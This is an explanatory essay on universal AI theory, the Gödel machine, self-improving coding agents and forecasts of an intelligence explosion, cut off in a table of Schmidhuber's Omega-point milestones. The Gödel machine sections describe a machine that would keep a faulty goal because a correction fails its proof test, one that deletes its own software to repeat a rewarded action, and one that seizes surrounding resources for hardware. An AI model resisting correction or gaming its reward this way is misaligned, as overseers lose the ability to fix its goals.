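# Intelligence explosion and human obsolescence in the writings of Schmidhuber, Hutter and their students

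## What is universal AI theory, and who taught whom?

Universal AI theory is the mathematical study of agents that perform optimally across all computable environments, meaning every world whose behaviour a computer program could in principle reproduce. Marcus Hutter, a physicist by training, founded it in 2000 when he defined an ideal agent named AIXI. He developed the theory over the following years in Switzerland, in the research group of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher who also designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber says that AIs will leave humans behind, and he finds this acceptable. Hutter has analysed the same prospect in detail without saying whether it would be good. Several of their students, among them Shane Legg and Jan Leike, treat it as a danger that humans must avert, although they drew on the same mathematics.

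An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by machines improving machines. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites a 1965 text by the mathematician I. J. Good for the idea. He distinguishes it from a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly whether or not anything becomes more intelligent, and from an intelligence singularity, which would require infinite intelligence in finite time. An intelligence explosion can therefore level off and still count as one. Succession is the replacement of humans by AIs as the leading form of intelligence, and a successionist welcomes it. An explosion need not lead to succession, since humans might stay in charge of machines far more intelligent than themselves. Succession might also happen without an explosion, after centuries of slow progress. Human obsolescence is the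 condition in which humans no longer matter to how anyone runs or develops the world. It goes further than succession, since a species can lose the lead and keep some influence.

### Solomonoff induction

The theory rests on a method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose an observer has seen the symbols 010101 and has to guess the next one. Infinitely many rules fit what has appeared so far, and they disagree about what follows. Solomonoff's answer was to keep every rule that fits, provided a computer program can express it, and to give shorter programs more weight. In formula, the weight of a sequence *x* is

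$$M(x) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *U* is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program; *q* is a program written in bits; and ℓ(*q*) is its length. The sum covers every program whose output begins with *x*. The factor 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*) is the chance of producing *q* by tossing a fair coin once for each bit, so *M*(*x*) is the chance that a program generated this way prints output beginning with *x*. To predict the next bit, the observer compares the value of *M* for *x* followed by 0 with its value for *x* followed by 1.

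Suppose only two programs fit the sequence 010101. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever; the other is 14 bits long and prints only ones after the third "01". The shorter program gets 2⁴ = 16 times as much weight, so Solomonoff induction gives the next symbol a 16 in 17 chance of being 0. If the next symbol is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

Hutter traces the two halves of this procedure to Epicurus, who taught that one should discard no hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and Ockham, who taught that one should prefer the simplest. Solomonoff's main theorem is that his predictions converge rapidly on the true probabilities if any computable process generates the data. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, calls the scheme the best one can do in a very general sense, but adds that nobody can compute it.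 No computer can finish the sum, because no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will ever print another symbol.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program prints it. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself.

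### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only observes, while an agent also acts, and its actions change what it observes next. Decision theory already prescribed the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment, and Solomonoff had supplied probabilities for an observer who does not know them. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter used Solomonoff's probabilities in decision theory in place of the unknown true ones.

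AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*ₖ, which is simply a number. The agent lives for *m* cycles. In the version that Hutter gave in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), its choice fits on one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

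The line is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's, except that each program *q* now stands for a possible environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. For any imagined future, the sum adds up the weights of all the environments that would produce it. The bracket contains the reward the agent would collect in that future from now until the end of its life. The alternating symbols on the left represent the planning. AIXI averages over everything the environment might return, chooses the best action in reply, and repeats this in chronological order down to the last cycle, much as a chess program searches through moves and counter-moves. Learning needs no separate rule, because the sum excludes any environment whose output contradicts the real history.

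Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and two environments still fit its observations. One takes 3 bits to describe and gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever. The other takes 5 bits and gives a reward of 10 for pulling the right. Neither gives any reward for the other lever. Pulling left is worth 1/8 × 1 = 0.125, and pulling right is worth 1/32 × 10 = 0.3125. AIXI pulls right, even though it considers the simpler environment four times as likely, because the reward in the other is ten times as large.

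The agent receives its reward from outside, along with its observations, and the formula doesn't specify what earns it. In his first report, Hutter called the reward "credit" and had the environment supply it. In 2012 he imagined a robot with an AIXI brain whose reward combines its battery level and the state of its body with praise or punishment from a teacher. AIXI's only goal is to maximize its total reward, so its designers have to express whatever they want from it through the reward.

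Nobody can build AIXI either, because it contains Solomonoff's sum. Hutter named this as the model's major drawback from the start and devised a bounded variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length *l* and a running time *t* per cycle. Its computing time grows in proportion to *t* × 2ˡ. With a length limit of 100 bits, 2ˡ already exceeds 10³⁰, and Hutter concedes on *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* that this factor rules out a direct implementation. Rougher approximations do run, and one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

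Researchers took longer to work out how far exact AIXI is from being computable. In 2012 Hutter described it as "limit-computable", which means that a program could print guesses at the right action that eventually stop changing, though nobody would know when they had stopped. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, because the guesses may flip back and forth forever when two actions are exactly or almost equally good. Leike also showed that versions of AIXI that need only choose an action whose value is within a small margin of the best are limit-computable.

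Leike's other results were more fundamental, because they concerned the claim that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, partly because it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proved that every policy has this property once the class of environments includes all the computable ones, because for any behaviour, however foolish, some computable environment rewards exactly that behaviour. He also showed that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of the universal computer *U*, which determines which programs are short. Under what he called a dogmatic prior, AIXI expects no further reward if it departs from a given routine. As long as the routine keeps yielding some reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers the mistake. A pure predictor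 recovers from a bad choice of *U* as data accumulate, but an agent can fail to recover because its own actions affect which data it sees.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same machinery into a yardstick. Their verbal definition, which Leike quotes, runs: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version, which Legg and Hutter (2007) presented in *Universal Intelligence*, is

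$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is π, and *E* is the set of all computable environments. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled so that the maximum is 1. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so an environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much.

In a simple example, three machines have two levers each and complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A always pulls the left lever. Agent B experiments until it finds the pattern, and by doing so loses 30 per cent of the available reward on every machine.

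| Environment | Weight | Value for agent A | Value for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Left and right pay in turn | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Right pays three times, then left once, and so on | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Agent A scores higher, although it learns nothing and has the lower plain average (0.58 against 0.70), because it is perfect in the world with the most weight. This toy result illustrates the effect of the weights and shouldn't be read as a judgment on learning, since the real measure sums over infinitely many environments, and an agent that only ever pulls left would fail in most of them. If we choose another universal computer, on which the third machine has the shortest program and the first has the longest, agent A's score falls to 0.375 while agent B's stays at 0.61, so B now ranks higher although neither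 agent behaves differently. Leike concluded from the general form of this problem that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

*Universal Intelligence* has also drawn criticism from outside computer science. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Without that preference for simplicity, Legg and Hutter would need another way to weight infinitely many environments, and any choice would favour some agents over others.

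AIXI gets the highest score that any agent can get on this measure, because both use the same weights and AIXI is defined as the agent that does best under them. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter describe the measure as a variant of an ordering that Hutter had already built into the theory of AIXI. Intelligence in this sense is purely a matter of getting reward, so honesty or kindness raises an agent's score only in environments that reward it.

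### The lineage

Hutter took his doctorate in physics in Munich and then worked on medical software. His first report on universal AI theory appeared in April 2000, with a private Munich address and no institute on its title page. Later that year he joined Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano.

In the acknowledgements to *The New AI*, Schmidhuber states that his grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation funded Hutter's work. The grant's title, "Unification of universal inductive inference and sequential decision theory," also describes AIXI. The Munich report had already set out the agent, so the grant can hardly have paid for the original idea. It paid for the years of proofs and papers that developed the idea into a theory, and Schmidhuber's reference list in *New Millennium AI* puts Hutter's 2005 book on the subject under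 the same grant. A biographical notice from the Lifeboat Foundation dates AIXI to 2002 and names Schmidhuber and Legg as its co-developers. The report of 2000, which Hutter signed alone, rules out both claims, and Hutter did not hire Legg until 2003.

Schmidhuber therefore hosted Hutter and held his grant, but was not his teacher. They wrote several technical papers together, including one with Alexey Chernov in 2007 on how much error a Solomonoff predictor can still make after it has seen some data.

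Legg was formally Hutter's doctoral student, taken on to investigate AIXI. He defended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Lugano on 17 June 2008. The notice of the defence from USI, the university in Lugano (2008), lists Hutter as research advisor and Schmidhuber as co-advisor. The title page of Legg's thesis (2008) names only Hutter as supervisor, so on paper Hutter was the main influence. By the time of the defence, Hutter was a professor at the Australian National University in Canberra.

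In his thesis, Legg used AIXI, an ideal agent that cannot be computed, to study what very intelligent machines could and could not be. He showed that an algorithm's power to predict is limited by its own complexity, so no simple program can be an extremely powerful predictor. AIXI's one-line formula is not an exception, because it would take infinite computation to run. Powerful, complex predictors do exist, but past a certain point nobody can prove that any particular program is one.

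The next students were in Canberra, where Leike submitted his thesis in November 2016. In it he thanks Hutter for being "an amazing supervisor" and for the theory "without which this thesis would not have existed", though the thesis undermines several of the theory's claims. He also thanks eleven fellow students, not all of whom were writing doctorates under Hutter. One who was, Tom Everitt, wrote *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Elliot Catt, a later doctoral student supervised by Hutter and Joel Veness, finished in April 2022 with *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Schmidhuber had no formal role in supervising Leike or Catt, and his direct tie to the younger generation is through Legg.

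Hutter also worked with people who were not his doctoral students. He hired Jan Poland in 2003, Daniil Ryabko in 2005 and Peter Sunehag in 2009 as postdoctoral researchers, and they already had doctorates and views of their own. Laurent Orseau, whom Leike thanks for "sharing so many intriguing ideas", and Michael Cohen were co-authors. Cohen gave Oxford University as his address in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020). When Hutter and a co-author agree in a joint paper, that is weaker evidence of what he taught than a thesis he supervised, and the younger author may just as easily have influenced him.

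The collaboration has continued. In 2019 Hutter moved to DeepMind, the London AI company where Legg also works. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists two 2025 papers by Hutter and Cohen, one of them written with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

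## Why did the founders expect machines to improve themselves without human help?

Solomonoff and Schmidhuber came to expect self-improving machines in different ways. Solomonoff, whose method of prediction underlies the whole theory, expected computers to eventually do computer research themselves, and he calculated how fast the field would then grow. Schmidhuber designed a program that could improve its own code without a human researcher.

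### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) lists milestones from the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where the modern field started, to a machine many times as capable as all computer scientists together. The milestones in between are a general theory of problem solving, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, a machine that can read almost any English text, and a machine near the human level in fields such as mathematics and science. Solomonoff considered the general theory the bottleneck and thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. Nobody had a self-improving machine in 1985. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had succeeded in several fields, could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

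Solomonoff's forecast therefore rested on price. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million, and he expected the price to go on halving every four years or so. Training the first human-level machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little. At some point, then, money would buy computer scientists, and those computer scientists would work on making computers cheaper. He put this into two equations:

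$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, and it starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. The first equation states that the community grows by whatever the money buys. The second states that computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173 so that a community of constant size would halve the price every four years, as in the past. When the machines match the humans in number, *c* is 2 and the price halves every two years instead. Together the equations give

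$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A\,(c^2-1)}{2} + R$$

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinitely large at a definite date for any positive *R*. Solomonoff called this date the "infinity point". If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1), the infinity point is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

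The growth is also very uneven. With the middle budget, the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten years to become ten times as large. About a year later, some six weeks before the infinity point, it passes a hundred times its original size. Halfway through, the figures would look fairly ordinary.

Solomonoff estimated that ten thousand human-level machines would match the field. They would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to the middle budget, which puts the infinity point around 2036. Schmidhuber's series of historic breakthroughs converges a few years later, around 2040, at his Omega point.

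He expected growth by a factor of at least 100, not infinite growth, because an infinite result in science, he wrote, usually means that the equations have stopped applying. He thought the weak point in his forecast was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price drops had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to lower the price by several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He added in an afterthought that he might have underestimated the price of a brain's worth of hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, but had probably overestimated the number of machines by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine would cooperate far better than people can by talking.

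### The doubling argument

The same reasoning has a shorter form. Suppose that researchers who think at human speed need two years to double the speed of computers, and that machines then take over the research. The first machines work at human speed and need two years. Their successors run twice as fast, so they get through two subjective years, meaning two years' worth of thinking, in one calendar year. The generation after that needs six months, and so on:

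$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After four years the speed would be infinite. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made a similar claim about intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that machines more intelligent than humans would create still more intelligent ones in ever less time, and that he would be surprised if the first smarter-than-human machines appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

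The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much thinking as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of 8 years. If each takes twice as much, every doubling lasts two years and the machines only keep up the old pace. If the difficulty rises any faster, progress slows down even though the researchers keep speeding up. Solomonoff's second equation contains the same assumption, since a researcher lowers the price of computing by the same percentage however low it already is.

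The argument also assumes that research consists only of thinking. If every doubling requires six months to build a factory or wait for an experiment, there can be at most two doublings a year, and speed cannot become infinite in a finite time. Finally, the series describes only speed. Hutter gave much of his attention to the separate question of whether a faster machine is also more intelligent.

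### What Solomonoff expected for society

Solomonoff worried that people would have no time to adapt. He thought a scientific community a hundred times as large might produce a century's discoveries in a single year, and he listed examples from the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs and lasers. Even with decades to think about nuclear energy, people had, in his judgment, gained relatively little from it.

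He hoped that the machines themselves would help. They could explain each new technology in terms that humans understood, and he thought people would be foolish to use a technology that the machines could not explain this way. They could also predict the results of political decisions, but he saw that publishing a prediction can change the events it concerns. Two different predictions might each come true if published, one in which many people get hurt and another in which nobody does. For such cases he wanted to give the machine "ethical guidelines" or let a human decide which prediction to publish.

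That is the only place where Solomonoff considered what values a machine should have. In the rest of the essay, people own the machines and decide what to do with their answers, and he did not ask what would happen if a machine pursued an aim of its own. He feared that people might use the new knowledge unwisely, but still looked forward to a future "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past".

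### How the Gödel machine works

Solomonoff's equations include a growing number of researchers and a falling price, but they don't describe how a machine would improve itself. Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a way in *Gödel Machines*. He complained that ordinary learning programs can change only the parts of themselves that a programmer has left open, so humans still have to invent better learning methods and prove that they are better. He wanted the machine to do both. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

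A Gödel machine is a computer that runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the outside world and may use any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. Both are stored in memory that the machine can overwrite.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements that it accepts without proof. Some of them describe the hardware, for instance how the contents of memory change when the processor carries out an instruction. Others give the machine's own initial program. This involves no vicious circle, since a program can include the means to print itself. Further axioms cover arithmetic, probability and whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be no more than that some computable process governs it. The remaining axioms define the utility function, the formal goal that the machine maximises. In Schmidhuber's standard example,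 this is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\,\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here *s* is the machine's state, *Env* is the environment's state, *r*(τ) is the reward at time τ, *t* is the present time, and *T* is the end of the machine's lifetime. The axioms also account for the time computation takes, so time spent looking for proofs counts against the total reward.

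AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, writes out all proofs in order of length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs programs that generate proofs, giving each a share of the time equal to its prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. In the tenth round, a program with a probability of 1/8 gets 2¹⁰ × 1/8 = 128 steps, and this number doubles each round. The programs cannot insert a false step into a proof because they can add only axioms, valid inferences from earlier lines, and observations of the machine's own memory.

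Each of these programs may also propose replacement code. The searcher then looks for a proof of a single theorem:

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) \;>\; u(\text{leave the code alone and keep searching})$$

The machine changes nothing until it has the proof. It then transfers control to the new code, which may rewrite all of the software, including the searcher and the axioms.

Schmidhuber's main result, the global optimality theorem, is that a rewrite made in this way is the best one available. This is because the right-hand side of the inequality, the value of continuing to search, includes the value of any rewrite the machine could adopt later. Suppose that one rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but delete the proof searcher, and that the searcher, if left running, would soon find another worth 150. Waiting is then worth nearly 150, so the inequality is false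 for the first rewrite, and a machine with true axioms will not find a proof of it. The left-hand side, the value of the new code, likewise depends on everything that code will later do to itself, so one proof covers the whole chain of future self-modifications.

"Best" here means best by the given utility function, relative to the machine's initial axioms and searcher. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. A machine with a mistaken description of its hardware or surroundings could prove that a harmful rewrite was an improvement. Schmidhuber acknowledged that real hardware makes errors and suggested a version that works with probabilities throughout.

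### Why nobody has built one

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine must therefore skip every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, who argued that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. But engineers adopt most improvements because they work in trials, and hardly ever because of a proof.

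The time the search takes is a more serious obstacle. Schmidhuber guarantees that his searcher needs at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-generating program, but that factor is 1 divided by the program's prior probability, or 2¹⁰⁰ for a program of 100 bits. The same factor makes AIXItl impractical. Schmidhuber replied that a Gödel machine, unlike AIXItl, can remove the factor by rewriting its own searcher. This is true in principle, but the machine has to find that first rewrite with its original, slow searcher. In some cases the proof is short. For example, if AIXItl is the initial program and pressing a lever forever earns the maximum reward, the machine may quickly prove that it should skip AIXItl's enormous preparations and press the lever.

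Schmidhuber ended the paper by asking which theorems a designer should supply in advance, so that the searcher does not have to prove everything from scratch. Nobody has found an answer good enough to build the machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version "remained elusive" until agents based on large language models arrived, and the best-known of those agents do not use proofs.

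### A proof about any goal whatever

The optimality theorem holds for any utility function that can be written down formally, which Schmidhuber counts as an advantage over AIXItl. It therefore doesn't establish whether the goal is good for people. One of his examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour, searches for hidden depots and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives. A Gödel machine controlling this robot would adopt any rewrite that provably found petrol faster, without having to prove anything about the effect on others who needed the petrol. Elsewhere he imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that spends ten of them building itself faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. A Gödel machine doesn't always make itself more intelligent, though. If repeating one simple action as quickly as possible earns the most reward, it may delete most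 of its software, including the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine may replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better by the standard of the old one. Schmidhuber cites this requirement when people ask whether the machine might switch to a bogus goal that promises huge rewards. But if the designers left something out of the utility function, a correction that reduced the machine's reward under the old definition would fail the same test, and the machine would keep the faulty goal.

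### Testing instead of proof

Schmidhuber had relied on tests before he turned to proofs. In the 1990s his success-story algorithm let a learning program modify itself, checked from time to time whether reward was coming in faster than before, and undid changes that had not helped. Language models that write code have since made this approach practical for whole programs.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the demand for proof. They argue that nobody can prove in advance whether a change to an agent based on a language model will help, since even an extra tool for running tests may help one model and confuse another. Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Python program that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent studies the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes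 it into its program. The system tests the resulting child on programming tasks and keeps it in an archive if it can still edit code. It then draws the next parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children but leaving every agent some chance. This breadth mattered because the line that led to the best agent passed through two versions that scored below their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems from Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent's inventions included an editing tool that changed one passage instead of replacing the whole file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The improvements also carried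 over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench and the first agent 19 per cent.

Better programs are not necessarily better at improving programs, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its early gains soon tapered off. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that earlier improvements helped the system find later ones, rather than each modification being an independent trial.

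Even so, the language model, which supplies most of such an agent's intelligence, stayed fixed, and the agents had no access to the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues confined the agents to isolated environments and found no sign of malicious behaviour, but they warn that if a benchmark fails to capture what people want, repeated self-modification could make the mismatch worse with each generation. The Gödel machine has the same weakness if its utility function fails to capture what people want.

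### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber returned to the subject as a co-author of the next version. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first released in October 2025, that an agent that programs well may still produce weak descendants. They compared the scores that the Darwin version uses to pick parents with the later success of each agent's descendants, and found a correlation of only 0.29 on a set of SWE-bench tasks. Their system therefore judges an agent by the pooled test results of the agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade.

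Suppose that agent A has passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants 8 of 30, while agent B has passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 20 of 30. The Darwin version favors A because A's own score is higher. The Huxley version scores each agent together with its descendants, as a clade. A's clade gets 14 out of 40 and B's gets 24 out of 40, so this version is more likely to choose B to produce further children. Clade scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the success of later descendants.

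The paper links its system to the original Gödel machine by proving that anyone who knew the true long-run value of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts, that one can repeat a test under identical conditions, and that finding proofs uses no resources. Schmidhuber's 2003 machine could not start over, and every step of its search used resources. The theorem thus applies to a much easier problem, and the working system has to estimate the clades' values.

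The starting agent solved 24 of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark from which humans had removed unsolvable tasks. The best agent from the Darwin version solved 32, and the best from the Huxley version solved 34. A difference of two tasks is weak evidence that the Huxley version is better. Its saving in computation is more impressive, since it used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin version used 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley version raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, which was then the highest for any system built on the model GPT-5 mini.

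Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level design. The fairest test of that claim uses the 207 tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that played no part in the agent's evolution. With both agents using GPT-5 mini, the evolved agent solved 83 of these tasks and the leading human-designed agent solved 82. The starting agent had solved 72, so the system did learn something general, and its agent matched the human-designed one without clearly surpassing it. Like its predecessor, the system changed only the program around the language model, not the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

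Later systems have removed some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions one, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The series of names has continued with *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Changzhi Liu and four co-authors, which describes coding agents that improve through what it calls comparative evolution.

### Does AI research already feed on itself?

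Solomonoff's forecast was about the whole research community, and experiments on single agents cannot test it. I. J. Good had written that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it need not, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than machines become better at finding them. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress in AI keeps speeding up while the supply of human researchers and computing power stays constant. In their model this happens when

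$$r \times s \times k > 1$$

The return to research, *r*, is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and *k* is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate from past data that *k* is 6.5. The least certain quantity is *s*, the proportion by which one extra point of capability raises the productivity of AI research. For the product of *r*, *k* and *s* to exceed 1, *s* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that *s* has been around 9 per cent since coding agents came into use.

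With that figure the product is about 0.6. An advance that adds 1 per cent to research effort then leads, through better algorithms and more capable AI, to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.34 and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. The total gain is finite, unlike in the doubling argument, where speed grows without limit in a finite time. AI therefore multiplies the progress that comes from people and additional computing power but cannot yet sustain an acceleration without them. Solomonoff's equations rule this outcome out because they contain no diminishing returns, but Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research.

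Their conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The annual tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages together. Using that figure and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged makes *r* about 2.1 and lowers the threshold for *s* to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher.

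The estimate of *s* relies largely on self-reports. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while the figure in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 times. According to another report, the lines of code merged per engineer per day were eight times the 2024 level. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial. They are more confident that the return has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

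The formula and the doubling argument both leave out some obstacles. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models. A machine that thinks faster still has to wait for experiments to run. AI may also speed up some parts of the work much more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also consider the possibility that AI speeds up only tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, in which case gains in the rest of the economy would be far smaller.

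*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) arrives at a similar threshold using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The speed of AI progress alone doesn't show whether the threshold has been passed. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very rapid while the number is still below 1 if that progress comes from other sources.

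## What does Schmidhuber think will happen to humans, and why is he not alarmed?

Schmidhuber expects AIs to overtake humans within a few decades and then spread through the galaxy, where humans cannot follow, but he does not regard this as a catastrophe. He gets his date, around 2040, from the spacing of great events in the past, whereas Solomonoff calculated his infinity point from the falling price of computing.

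### The Omega series

He noticed the pattern in computer science first. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623. About two centuries later Charles Babbage conceived a computer controlled by a program, and about a century after that Gödel laid the foundations of theoretical computer science while Konrad Zuse built the first working machines. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in 1990, roughly another half-century on. Schmidhuber concluded that each major breakthrough comes about twice as fast as the one before. If the next takes 25 years and every later interval is half its predecessor, then

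$$1990 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + \cdots = 2040$$

Schmidhuber calls the date on which the intervals shrink to zero the Omega point, a term he took from the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. The date depends on the starting year. If the intervals are exactly 200, 100, 50 years and so on, starting in 1623, they add up to 400 years and end in 2023.

In the same paper he extended the pattern to more than 40,000 years of human history, with a lifetime of 80 years as the unit. The milestones fall at

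$$t_n = 2040 - 80 \times 2^n$$

where *n* starts at 9 and goes down by one each time, so that every milestone is half as far from 2040 as the last. For the invention of writing, *n* is 6, and the formula gives 2040 − 80 × 64, or roughly 3100 BC.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Events that Schmidhuber assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
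| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing and the first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, the spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | The largest empire in history, guns, Western printing, the Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | The Enlightenment and the first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, modern chemistry |
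| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, the structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web, universal AI theory |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Still in the future when he wrote in 2006 |

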